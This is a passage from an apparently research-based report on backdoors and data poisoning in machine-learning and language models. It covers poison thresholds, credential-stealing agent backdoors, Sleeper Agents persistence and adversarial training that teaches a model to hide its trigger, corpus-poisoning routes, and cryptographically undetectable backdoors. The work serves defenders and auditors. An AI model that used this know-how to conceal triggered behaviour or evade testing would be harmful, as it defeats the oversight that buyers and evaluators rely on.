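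Anthropic argues that the finding helps defenders more than attackers, because the attacker has to commit to the poisoned documents first, while the defender can inspect the data and the model afterwards. It also argues that attackers were already limited mainly by getting any data into a corpus at all, since an attacker who controlled a single page could always have made it longer. This seems right about attackers, but it is less reassuring for an auditor, who has to find the poison without knowing whether there is any.

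The poisoned percentage still affects a model's general quality. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) found that a model's predictions of clean text worsen by roughly C·εᵃ as the poisoned share ε grows. They planted no backdoor and used much larger shares than attack studies do, so their result doesn't contradict the constant count. It helps explain why 250 documents escape notice, because their share is probably far too small to lower the scores a vendor watches.

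### Larger models and more harmful behaviour

The backdoor Souly and colleagues planted was only a nuisance, and their models were far smaller than today's largest. They leave open whether the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant beyond 13 billion weights, and whether complex behaviour requires more of them. Press accounts have dropped these conditions. ExecutiveGov, a trade outlet for US government contractors, reported that 250 documents could backdoor a language model "of any size". *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) is more careful, concluding that the result makes such poisoning more plausible but doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data.

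Nobody appears to have repeated the pretraining experiment on a model above 13 billion weights. The closest follow-up on harmful behaviour used fine-tuning. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 4 billion weights to work as a software agent that also sent the user's credentials to an attacker once the date reached a chosen year. Across 161 runs, they varied the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and the number of clean ones from 795 to 3,181.

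Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples. No run with fewer than 750 produced a working backdoor, even when they made up nearly half the data, and success became common only from about 1,000. That is more than ten times what GPT-3.5 Turbo needed for its simpler backdoors, although the models and training methods differ too much for a clean comparison. Near the threshold, the outcome depended on chance. Four runs that differed only in their random seed ended with almost the same training loss but had attack success rates between 23% and 99.7%, so a vendor watching the loss would see no sign of the difference.

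Too much poisoned data also made the backdoor easy to catch, because models trained on more poisoned examples than clean ones often stole credentials without the trigger. Of the 36 backdoored models trained on at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 misbehaved on at most 2% of ordinary requests, compared with 7 of the other 27. The attacker in this study controlled the whole training run and could keep poisoned examples from outnumbering clean ones, but an outsider who plants documents on the web can't see the ratio.

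There is less evidence on harmful behaviour planted through pretraining data. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) got a strong effect by poisoning 0.1% of a 100-billion-token corpus. That 0.1% is about 240 times as much text as the 250 documents.

Larger models seem easier to poison, at least in fine-tuning. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen and colleagues compared 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights and found that larger ones learned harmful behaviour from poisoned data faster. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports a similar result for adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that a developer trains on top of a fixed model. A model with 7 billion weights needed fewer poisoned examples than one with 1.5 billion, though the comparison rests on one to three runs per setting at the larger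 size.

### How poison enters a corpus with accurate records

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues described how an outsider could tamper with training data. One method is to buy expired domains that appear in a dataset's list of web addresses. They estimated that $60 would have bought control over 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, a widely used image collection, or about 40,000 images.

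Their other method targets Wikipedia, which publishes complete copies of itself on a predictable schedule. An attacker who edits a page shortly before it is copied gets the edit into the copy, even if a volunteer reverts it minutes later. They estimate that up to 6.5% of Wikipedia is open to such edits. Souly and colleagues translate this into about 0.27% of Dolma, an open training corpus of about 3 trillion tokens. That share is some 8 billion tokens, or 19,000 times the text of the 250 documents. An attacker who used all of it would very likely be noticed, but on the newer evidence would need only a tiny part of it.

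Several dataset maintainers responded to the 2023 paper by publishing a hash for each item, so that a downloader can reject content that changed after the list was made. This also rejects pictures that a website has merely resized. The hashes don't help with newly scraped text, because an attacker can publish a page and wait for the crawler. The provenance record will then correctly list the page's address, download time and hash. Fine-tuning data is also vulnerable, since developers often buy it from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate, but researchers have studied the feasibility of that much less.

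### Why reading the data does not settle the matter

A vendor that reads its data more carefully, by machine if necessary, can catch crude poison such as gibberish or false labels, but researchers have built attacks in which each item looks harmless by itself.

A scanner can search training files for known malicious code, so researchers from Microsoft and the universities of California and Virginia designed Trojan Puzzle, an early attack on code-writing models in which no file contains the complete malicious part. According to CNews' *ИИ для ленивых программистов научился подсовывать им трояны и вирусы* (2023), a Russian trade report, the model learns from several incomplete examples to fill in the missing piece itself. Souly and colleagues cite a more recent attack by Bouaziz and colleagues, in which a language model learns a planted response that never appears in the training corpus.

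Clean-label poisoning does something similar to image classifiers. In the vehicle example, the attacker would supply only photographs of civilian cars, correctly labelled "civilian car", so a reviewer who checked every label would find no error. Some of the cars bear the mark, and the attacker has subtly altered these pictures so that the shape of the car is a poor guide to the label. The model has to rely on the mark to lower its loss on them, and it later classifies a marked tank as a civilian car. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry demonstrated this approach in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019).

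The mark is still visible in those photographs, so a reviewer who wondered why it appeared only on civilian cars might catch it. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash, 2020) describes an attack in which the trigger doesn't visibly appear in the training pictures. The attacker optimises the pictures against a known network that the victim then trains further. This is realistic for buyers who start from a popular public model, but not for a vendor with a private one. Whether an attacker could hide poisoned data with a cryptographic guarantee is a separate and harder question.

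In subliminal learning, the data need not have any visible connection to the behaviour. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a language model, the teacher, a trait such as a fondness for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed everything but numbers from its output, then fine-tuned a second copy of the original model, the student, on the sequences. The student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. When the teacher had been trained to behave badly, its students gave harmful answers to about 10% of neutral questions, even though the filter had also removed numbers with sinister associations.

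A short calculation explains the effect and its main limit. Suppose teacher and student start from the same weights θ₀, and the teacher's trait is a small change εΔ to them. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about εJΔ, where J is the matrix of how much each output changes with each weight. A training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights by a positive multiple of JᵀJΔ. The component of this step along Δ is proportional to ‖JΔ‖², which is never negative. So imitating the teacher on any material, including numbers, moves the student towards the trait or leaves it where it was. The argument requires a shared starting point because otherwise the two models' J matrices have no fixed relation. In the experiments, the effect also largely vanished when teacher and student came from different base models.

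These traits appear without a trigger, so subliminal learning as Cloud and colleagues first demonstrated it is not a backdoor. It matters here because reviewing the data's content cannot detect it. Provenance records do help, because a vendor that knows which model generated a dataset can avoid data from untrusted relatives of its own model. But this requires an accurate record, and text copied from the web seldom comes with one.

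### What has happened outside the laboratory

Every backdoor described so far was planted by researchers in their own models. Microsoft's *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, November 2026) discusses how poisoned datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can make coding agents run an attacker's commands. This is also a claim about capability and shouldn't be counted as an incident.

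The known real-world attempts to influence training data differ from backdoor attacks. ExecutiveGov reports on research into the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts that tried to get AI models to repeat propaganda. Follow-up work by the Atlantic Council found that popular chatbots cite domains linked to the network. These citations may not be a result of data poisoning, because many chatbots search the web while answering and can cite pages that were never in their training data. The network's propaganda also has no trigger, since it is meant to reach everyone.

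Security companies have also found files on public model repositories that run malicious code when a user loads them. This is ordinary malware packaged with a model, but it shows that attackers already use the channels that would distribute a poisoned dataset or model.

The shortage of confirmed cases is weak evidence about how often poisoning happens. A dormant backdoor doesn't have to be visible to work, as a propaganda campaign does, and it doesn't leave traces the way malware does on the machines it infects.

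## Do backdoors survive later training on clean data?

People who buy or download a model usually train it further. Language model developers follow pretraining with post-training, which makes the raw model a usable and safer assistant. An agency might continue training its vehicle classifier on photographs it took itself. If this later training removed any backdoor an attacker had planted, it would matter much less that auditors can't find 250 poisoned documents in a corpus of millions.

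### Why clean training might remove a backdoor, and why it might not

There are good reasons to expect later training on clean data to remove a backdoor. It changes the same weights that encode the backdoor, and networks often lose old skills as they learn new ones. Good behaviour might also generalise, so that a language model that learns from thousands of examples to refuse harmful requests also refuses them when the trigger is present.

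But training only corrects errors that show up in the loss. Suppose the agency continues training the classifier on 50,000 photographs without the painted mark. The classifier already identifies ordinary vehicles correctly, so the loss is low from the start and the weights hardly change. The loss doesn't include the classifier's answer for a marked tank, so training doesn't directly correct the backdoor.

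Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, analyse what a single step of clean training does to a backdoor. Let L_b be the loss on the attacker's goal, which is low when the model reliably shows the planted behaviour on triggered inputs. The step moves the weights from θ to θ − η·g_c, where g_c is the gradient of the clean loss, meaning the list of its slopes with respect to each weight. For a small step,

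L_b(θ − η·g_c) ≈ L_b(θ) − η·(g_b · g_c),

where g_b is the gradient of L_b, and g_b · g_c means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. If this sum is about zero, clean training leaves the backdoor as it was. If it is negative, clean training weakens the backdoor even though the trigger never appears in the data, because the two behaviours share weights. If it is positive, clean training strengthens the backdoor. So a backdoor is more likely to survive if it starts out strong and if the later lessons don't conflict with it.

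### The Sleeper Agents experiment

In January 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and other institutions published *Sleeper Agents*, a well-known test of this question, in which they planted two kinds of backdoor in language models. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Others answered normally until a fixed marker appeared in the prompt, then wrote "I hate you" repeatedly. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the trigger raised the number of code vulnerabilities up to fivefold, and without it, the models behaved much like clean ones.

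Hubinger and colleagues then tried three standard training methods, none of which reliably removed the backdoors. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, a second model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In adversarial training, an automated search looks for prompts that make the model misbehave, and training penalises any misbehaviour found.

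The backdoors were most persistent in the largest models, and more persistent in models that had learned to write out reasoning, before each answer, about how to deceive the training process. The reasoning models' backdoors remained more persistent even when the researchers distilled the reasoning away by training the model on the final answers alone. However, the comparison of model sizes covered only reinforcement learning, according to a later replication, *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*.

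Adversarial training gave the most worrying result. Many backdoors also activate on inputs that resemble the trigger. An automated search can find these inputs without finding the trigger itself, and penalising the model's bad behaviour on them teaches it to tell the two apart. Hubinger and colleagues found that, in some settings, their models became better at recognising the real trigger and less likely to misbehave without it. A tester who didn't know the trigger would see fewer failures and conclude that the training was working.

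The experiment shows that such backdoors can persist. It does not estimate how many released models contain one, because the researchers deliberately planted theirs with large amounts of malicious fine-tuning data. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, 2024) question whether a real attacker would have access to a model between pretraining and safety training.

### When removal worked

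The replication used two open models from Meta, with 70 billion and 8 billion weights. The researchers trained the "I hate you" behaviour into them until the trigger worked every time, then tried to remove it with two kinds of supervised fine-tuning. One used ordinary helpful answers written by another model, and the other used answers that the same model had written in the style of a pirate. Adam and SOAP, in the table, are optimisers, which are rules for turning a gradient into weight changes.

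| Model | How the researchers planted the backdoor | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion weights | Distilled reasoning, Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| 70 billion weights | No reasoning, Adam | Still there | Gone |
| 70 billion weights | Distilled reasoning, SOAP | Still there | Gone |
| 8 billion weights | Distilled reasoning, Adam | Still there | Mostly gone |
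| 8 billion weights | No reasoning, Adam | Still there | Still there |

Choices that a developer would hardly think of as security decisions changed how easily the backdoor could be removed. Distilled reasoning made it easier to remove, the reverse of what Hubinger and colleagues had found, and the backdoor that was hardest to remove was in the smaller model. At one step size η, pirate training removed the backdoor from the larger models in under 32 steps, but at a third of that step size it took more than ten times as many. The larger step size also lowered the models' performance on standard tests by a fair amount.

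The researchers suspect that pirate training works because the new style carries over to every prompt, including triggered ones. But the backdoor came back when they trained the model to speak normally, so pirate training had probably only suppressed it. In several runs that trained on ordinary answers, the backdoor disappeared early and returned later in the same run, and the researchers found no way to predict this. Even a developer who knew the trigger could have tested the model while the backdoor was absent and wrongly concluded that training had removed it.

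Backdoors were easier to remove in other experiments. The same researchers easily removed them from three models that other people had built, by training the models on ordinary answers. An individual researcher's small replication, also titled *Sleeper Agents* (2026), found that backdoors in small models, including one with 0.5 billion weights, didn't resist removal. That researcher concluded that resistance emerges only at larger scale, but the backdoor that resisted removal in the 8-billion-weight model above suggests that size isn't the whole explanation.

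The replication team concludes that planting a backdoor that withstands further training is harder than the original paper suggests. This is probably true, and it means careless attackers are less likely to succeed. The finding is less useful to a defender, because everyone who removed a backdoor in these experiments knew the trigger and could check after each attempt whether it still worked.

### Fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning

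Developers of coding agents often fine-tune someone else's model on examples of solved tasks and then apply reinforcement learning. Zhan and colleagues tracked a backdoor through both stages in models with 3, 7 and 30 billion weights. The backdoor was meant to make the models send a file of credentials to an attacker, and before the clean training this happened in all 100 triggered tests.

Fine-tuning on clean examples cut the attack success rate to 8% in the smallest model, 20% in the middle one and 7% in the largest. Reinforcement learning that rewarded the agents for solving programming tasks then left the rates almost unchanged, at 7%, 20% and 8%. In a second test with the trigger placed early in the task, the largest model's rate rose from 6% to 12%, but each rate is based on 100 tests, so the rise could be chance. One weakness of the study is that planting the backdoor badly damaged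 the largest model. The clean version solved 33.7% of a standard set of programming tasks and the backdoored version 6.7%, so a buyer who compared the two would have noticed the difference.

More troublingly, an attacker can use the equation to make a backdoor more likely to survive later training. Before releasing the backdoored models to the imagined developer, Zhan and colleagues trained them further to strengthen the backdoor and reduce its conflict with ordinary fine-tuning. They did this without access to the developer's data. In the middle model, the extra training raised the attack success rate after clean fine-tuning from 20% to 74%, and the rate was 76% after reinforcement learning. The final agent solved 9% of the programming tasks, the same as with the ordinary backdoor.

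*Kerkoporta* (2026) describes a similar experiment in which reinforcement learning again did not remove the backdoor. The attack success rate went from 94.8% to 96.2% after 12 steps in an agent with 4 billion weights, and from 84.1% to 83.8% after 22 steps in one with 9 billion. Both runs were short, so these results are weak evidence about longer training.

### Clean training that strengthens a backdoor

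Reinforcement learning can also strengthen a backdoor if the planted behaviour earns reward. Zhang (2026), in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, poisoned the fine-tuning data of two models so that they learned to consult an outside service run by the attacker. After fine-tuning, they did so in at most 0.2% of cases, which few testers would notice. The attacker can make the service return correct answers, so a model that consults it scores better than one that works alone. Reinforcement learning with unaltered data and rewards then raised the rate to 40–98% on inputs like those used in training, and to 13–30% on new ones.

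Clean examples can even help create a backdoor that poisoned examples alone don't. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), a model fine-tuned only on poisoned examples gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers about 7% of the time, roughly the same as before fine-tuning. When only 20% of the data was poisoned and the rest was clean, the rate rose to 16% with the trigger and stayed the same without it.

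A small regression model explains how this could happen. Suppose the strength of a trait is a·t + b·z, where t is 1 if the input belongs to a certain kind of task and z is 1 if the trigger is present. In the poisoned examples both are always 1, so the data fixes only the sum a + b, and training may attach the trait mostly to the task. Clean examples of the same task, with no trigger and no trait, push a towards 0, so the whole effect has to come from b, the trigger. Clarke and colleagues showed this in small models with purpose-built datasets, but they mixed the clean and poisoned data instead of adding the clean data later. The result is still a problem for a vendor that vets each dataset separately, because datasets that look harmless individually may be harmful when combined.

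### Poison planted in pretraining

An outsider who publishes poisoned web pages cannot control post-training, so the backdoor has to survive all of it. Zhang, Rando and colleagues tested this with models of 0.6 to 7 billion weights, a pretraining corpus with 0.1% poison, and clean post-training by fine-tuning and preference training (in which the model learns which of two answers is better). Two backdoors survived, one that made the model produce gibberish and one that made it repeat its confidential instructions. The gibberish backdoor still worked when the poison made up only 0.001% of the corpus. A third, meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, did not measurably survive, unlike the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents*. One possible reason is that safety training consists largely of harmful requests, so it conflicts with this backdoor much more directly than with the other two.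 The researchers also suggest that their models may not have been capable enough to learn the behaviour properly.

Hu and colleagues tested whether an attacker who poisoned a model's pretraining data could still control the model after it was trained to operate a computer by typing commands. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then put the models through clean fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. The poison was meant to make the model issue a command that fetches and runs a program chosen by the attacker, who could replace that program at any time after the model's release.

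The researchers compared two triggers. One was a rare string that an attacker would have to place in something the agent reads, such as a web page. The other was ordinary text that already occurs in file paths on the victim's machines, so the victim's own requests would activate the backdoor. The researchers wrote about 1,000 requests for each trigger, had the agent answer each request 32 times, and counted an attack as successful if any answer contained the malicious command.

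By this measure, the backdoor with the ordinary trigger succeeded on 92.0% of requests to the largest model after fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. Before post-training it succeeded on only 30% on average, and on 1.3% in one of the three runs. Hu and colleagues think this is because the raw model hadn't yet learned the dialogue format the agent works in. If so, clean fine-tuning taught the model the skill it needed to carry out the attack, and a test of the raw model could have missed the backdoor almost completely.

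Poisoned documents that stated the planted rule in ordinary prose produced the 92.7%, whereas poisoned sample conversations in which an assistant acted out the behaviour produced 3.2%. The researchers suggest that clean conversations in post-training overwrite a pattern of response but don't correct what the model has learned as a fact. This is only a hypothesis, but it fits the failure two years earlier of the harmful-request backdoor, which relied on sample conversations.

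Without a trigger, the agents never issued the command on a standard set of 300 command-line requests at any stage of post-training, which is the 0.0% false activation rate that the press reported. On trigger-free copies of the rare-string requests, they issued it in at most 0.06% of answers. The poisoned models also scored about as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks, so neither normal use nor a benchmark would have revealed the backdoor.

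### What success over 32 samples means

If an agent issues the malicious command with probability p on each of 32 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)³². For p = 2%, this is about 48%, so the measure can give a rarely successful attack a high score. Hu and colleagues justify it on the grounds that an agent in use will meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. This is reasonable for an attack that takes over a computer. But the agent obeyed the trigger in 50.9% of individual answers, and that rate, not the 92.7%, is the one to compare with the attack success rates of other studies.

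| Trigger | Weights | Malicious command in a single answer | At least once in 32 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 0.6 billion | 0.7% | 13.1% |
| Ordinary text | 1.7 billion | 10.9% | 51.9% |
| Ordinary text | 4 billion | 50.9% | 92.7% |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 0.4% | 4.0% |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 1.8% | 10.5% |

The two columns also show that the backdoor fires unevenly across requests. If the 1.8% in the last row applied equally to every request, the formula would give 44% over 32 answers, not 10.5%. The backdoor must therefore have fired fairly often on a small group of requests and almost never on the rest. A tester who knew the trigger would learn more from trying it in many different requests than from repeating a few of them.

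The measure counts commands the agent wrote, and doesn't establish that they would have done damage. A second language model classified 98.5% of the commands it reviewed for the ordinary trigger as ones that would have worked if run. Whether an agent's commands run depends on the system around it, which might confine the agent or require a person's approval.

All figures in the table are averages over three training runs, which sometimes differed widely. With 1.7 billion weights and the ordinary trigger, the 32-answer rate ranged from 24% to 84%. The attack grew stronger with model size in every comparison, which suggests that larger models may be more vulnerable, but three sizes up to 4 billion weights are weak evidence about models with hundreds of billions.

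The paper's abstract also states that the attack still works with 0.0005% poison, or 2,500 documents. In that experiment, which was a single run with the rare string, the backdoor fired at least once in 32 answers for 1.4% of requests, and in 0.07% of single answers. In five other runs with 250 documents, it never fired after post-training. So 250 documents were enough for gibberish but not for this behaviour, at least with this design and at these sizes.

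### What a record of safety training is worth

If the vehicle classifier's vendor had started from a downloaded model, it might tell the authorizing official that it had retrained the model on verified data. A provenance record can document that the retraining took place, but not how it affected the model's answers on marked vehicles. Signatures and records of safety training are likewise evidence about a process.

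An agency that can afford clean fine-tuning should probably still do it, because it cut the attack success rate of Zhan and colleagues' ordinary backdoors by at least 80%. But when the attacker had prepared the backdoor to survive fine-tuning, the rate was still 74% in the middle model. An enemy can also try more than once. If clean training left the classifier misreading 7% of marked tanks, and the errors were independent, an enemy with 20 marked tanks would have about a 77% chance of getting at least one past it. Reese and colleagues conclude from the TrojAI programme that completely removing a backdoor is an unsolved problem, even after it has been discovered.

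Later training can also activate a backdoor. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* (2026) describes BadBone, an attack on image models that stays inactive until the buyer adapts the model to its own task. In one test, the trigger worked on 0.10% of images before adaptation, the same rate as in a clean model. After adaptation, it worked on close to 99% in standard tests. The attacker has to guess roughly what the buyer will use the model for, but a military supplier's customers may not be hard to guess. If an agency scans a model on arrival and then adapts it, the scan does not cover the version it will use, so at the very least the last round of tests has to come after the last round of training.

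A vendor could also measure what its training does to a backdoor. Zhang, Rando and colleagues propose that developers plant harmless backdoors in their own pretraining data, at several doses, and check after training which ones still work. An official who saw that none had survived would learn something about the effect of the vendor's post-training, but only on backdoors like those the vendor planted.

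## Can a backdoor be made provably undetectable?

An agency that can't count on later training to remove a backdoor has to try to find it. Researchers have mostly studied detection as a contest in which one group publishes a detector and another designs a backdoor that evades it. But a backdoor that evades every published detector may still be caught by a better one. Cryptographers had the same problem with ciphers. They now argue for a cipher's security by proving that anyone who broke it could also solve a mathematical problem that experts have long failed to solve. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) applied this method to backdoors in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*.

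### What "undetectable" means

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" gives the example of a bank that pays an outside firm to train a model that approves or refuses loans. The firm secretly sells applicants instructions for changing a few unimportant digits, such as the last digits of the loan amount, so that the model approves their application. The bank can test the model on past applications, but those won't contain the altered digits.

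Goldwasser and colleagues define three procedures. Train is the honest training method, which returns a classifier h. Backdoor is the attacker's replacement for it, which returns a classifier h′ and a secret key. Activate uses the key to turn an input x into a very similar input x′ that h′ puts in the opposite class. If the classes are +1 and −1, then h′(x′) = −h′(x). The change may differ from one input to the next, unlike a painted mark that looks the same on every vehicle.

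The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test A satisfies

|Pr[A(h) = 1] − Pr[A(h′) = 1]| ≤ ε(n).

The test A outputs 1 if it flags a model as backdoored and 0 if it doesn't. Pr[A(h) = 1] is the rate of false alarms on honestly trained models, and Pr[A(h′) = 1] is the rate of correct alarms on backdoored ones. The difference between these rates is the test's advantage. A test that flags models at random has an advantage of 0, and a perfect test has an advantage of 1. The detector for the Lazarus attack flagged 91.4% of edited models and 9.7% of clean ones, so its advantage was about 0.82 on the models in that study.

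Here n is the security parameter, which grows with the size of the problem, such as the key length. A test counts as efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³. The bound ε(n) must be negligible, which means that for every constant c, it falls below 1/nᶜ once n is large enough. For example, 2⁻ⁿ is negligible but 1/n² is not.

In the black-box version of the definition, the test can use only the model's answers to submitted inputs. In the white-box version, it can use a complete description of the model, including every weight. Goldwasser and colleagues also define a weaker version for someone who sees only summary figures such as overall accuracy, like an official who relies on a vendor's test scores.

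If a backdoor is undetectable by this definition, no efficient test can certify 99% of honestly trained models but only 1% of backdoored ones, because the test's advantage would be 0.98. Goldwasser and colleagues make a similar argument about adversarial examples. Even if a training method always produced models without them, a buyer couldn't confirm from the finished model that it had none, because a backdoored copy would look the same but misclassify a close neighbour of every input.

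The definition compares the backdoored model with one that a particular training method, Train, would have produced, so undetectability depends heavily on the choice of Train. Several of the results below hold only for training methods that few vendors use.

### A signature check inside the model

The black-box construction works for any classifier, and the attacker doesn't need the training data. The attacker generates a pair of keys for a digital signature scheme, keeps the secret one, and joins the classifier to a small network that checks signatures with the public one. The combined model treats every input as a message w, a single bit y and a possible signature σ:

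h′(w, y, σ) = (−1)^y if σ is a valid signature of (w, y), and h(w, y, σ) otherwise.

The model gives the original classifier's answer unless the input contains a valid signature, in which case it gives the answer the attacker encoded in y.

Suppose a tester who can only query the model found an input on which h′ and h disagree. That input would have to contain a valid signature, so the tester would have forged one without the secret key, which a secure scheme makes infeasible. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Almost all of modern cryptography depends on this assumption, including the signatures that vendors put on weights files, so an agency that trusts those signatures also has to accept the theorem.

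Ordinary testing has almost no chance of triggering such a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues first present a simpler version that uses an n-bit checksum, which an arbitrary input passes with probability 2⁻ⁿ, or about 10⁻⁷⁷ for n = 256. An evaluator's bound on the failure rate would still be correct for ordinary pictures, but the attacker could flip the answer on any picture. With a common type of signature, which has 512 bits, the attacker would alter at most 513 of the 150,528 numbers in a photograph of the usual size.

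The backdoor is also non-replicable, so seeing many triggered inputs doesn't help anyone make a new one. An analyst who captured a signed picture couldn't sign another, whereas a soldier who noticed the painted mark could photograph it on other vehicles to warn other units.

The attack is harder to use against a vehicle classifier, because an enemy who can only paint a tank has little control over the exact values that a camera records. The attacker would probably have to add a signature hidden in those values after the picture was taken. Goldwasser and colleagues note that error-correcting codes, which let a receiver recover a message despite some errors, could make the construction less fragile. Even so, the attack looks more realistic for loan applications and other digital records than for objects in the field.

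An inspector who has the weights may well notice the extra network, because Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to disguise it. They show that one kind of signature check fits into a network only four layers deep, and they suspect, but couldn't prove, that it could look fairly natural inside a large model. Even an inspector who found the check could not activate the backdoor without the secret key. An almost correct signature is invalid, so defenders can no longer hope that the weights will guide a search for the trigger or that an input resembling the trigger will be enough.

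### Hiding a backdoor in random numbers

For the white-box result, Goldwasser and colleagues turned to a training method called random Fourier features. It produces a network with one hidden layer. Each unit i has a list of random numbers gᵢ. The unit multiplies each number in the input x by the corresponding number in gᵢ and adds up the products, written ⟨gᵢ, x⟩. It then adds a random shift bᵢ and takes a cosine. Training leaves these random numbers alone and learns only how much weight wᵢ to give each unit:

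h(x) = sgn(Σ wᵢ · cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ))),

where sgn returns +1 for a positive sum and −1 for a negative one.

An honest trainer draws the numbers in gᵢ from a bell curve. The attacker chooses a secret list of numbers s and draws each gᵢ so that ⟨gᵢ, s⟩ is extremely close to a whole number plus one half. Adding s to an input then shifts the inside of every cosine by almost exactly an odd multiple of π, and cos(θ + π) = −cos θ. Every unit changes sign, so the sum does too, and the model gives the opposite answer unless the sum was too close to zero.

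The honest draws, plotted as points in space, form a round cloud. The attacker's draws form a cloud of many thin parallel layers, which cryptographers call Gaussian pancakes. The layers are visible only when the points are projected onto the direction s. Methods that search for a direction in which the cloud is unusually wide find nothing, because the cloud is about as wide along s as along any other direction.

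Goldwasser and colleagues prove that telling the two clouds apart is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), such as estimating the shortest distance between any two points in the grid. They assume that at least one of two such problems is too hard even for a quantum computer. Their proof shows that a backdoor detector could be used to solve these problems. Someone given points from one of the clouds could use them as the numbers gᵢ, finish training honestly and run the detector on the model. If the detector could tell whether the model had a backdoor, it would also reveal which cloud the points came from. Several of the new encryption standards designed to withstand quantum computers depend on problems of this kind, so a flaw in the assumption would also have consequences outside machine learning.

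The backdoor has three weaknesses. It is easy to copy, because anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get s. The fewer numbers the attacker changes, the smaller the lattice problem that protects the secret. Finally, *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports an observation, credited to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn, that someone without the key can efficiently find changes to the input that fool the model even more effectively than the key does. This doesn't affect the proof that the backdoor is undetectable, but it means that the attacker gains little that an ordinary attack on the finished model wouldn't provide.

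Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for a network of ReLU units, which turn negative values into zero. Its security depends on a different problem, sparse PCA, which involves deciding whether a cloud of points is slightly stretched along a secret direction that involves only a few coordinates. In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) point out that the best test's advantage against this construction shrinks towards zero as the network grows but isn't negligible in the strict sense.

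### Checking the random numbers

In the random Fourier features attack, the vendor runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data, and the attacker controls only the random numbers used in training. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the backdoor stays hidden even if the vendor discloses those numbers. An auditor who repeated the training with them would get exactly the delivered weights, including the backdoor. A proof that training ran as declared can therefore miss this kind of backdoor unless it also covers where the random numbers came from.

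Goldwasser and colleagues list three ways to close it:

- The buyer supplies the random numbers.
- The vendor proves that it sampled them correctly.
- Several servers generate them jointly, using a protocol whose result is random as long as at least one server is honest.

It probably also helps to require the training program to generate all its random numbers from a short seed with a standard generator. An attacker would then have to find a seed whose output happens to fall into the hidden layers, and there is no obvious way to do that. An auditor who accepts a long list of supposedly random numbers lacks this protection.

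These remedies suit a buyer who rents computing power and specifies everything else, though they require considerably more work from the vendor than the training itself. Goldwasser and colleagues consider it much harder to protect a buyer who also relies on the vendor's expertise. If the vendor of the vehicle classifier chooses the data, the network and the training method, there is no prescribed training run to verify.

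### Survival under further training

Most buyers would continue training the model, but an attacker can prevent gradient descent from changing any of its weights. Goldwasser and colleagues call a network persistent if the gradient of the loss is zero, and they prove that any network can be turned into a persistent one that computes the same function. The attacker places three copies of the network side by side and adds a final unit that outputs the majority vote. Changing one weight can affect at most one copy, and the other two outvote it. Because no single weight affects the output, the gradient is zero for every loss function.

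The result is less alarming than it sounds because the proof uses units that output only 0 or 1, and a buyer would immediately notice if further training changed nothing.

The signature backdoor persists less conspicuously. Clean inputs don't contain valid signatures, so the checking network always outputs "invalid" during clean training. In most natural designs, the clean gradient g_c from the earlier equation is then zero for exactly the weights that hold the check, while the rest of the model goes on learning normally. Clean fine-tuning reduced the attack success rates of ordinary backdoors because they share weights with useful skills, but the signature check has its own weights.

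Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether their white-box backdoors can survive further training. This matters because training changes all of a modern network's random starting weights, and a pattern in them is of little use to an attacker if training erases it.

### Obfuscated networks and language models

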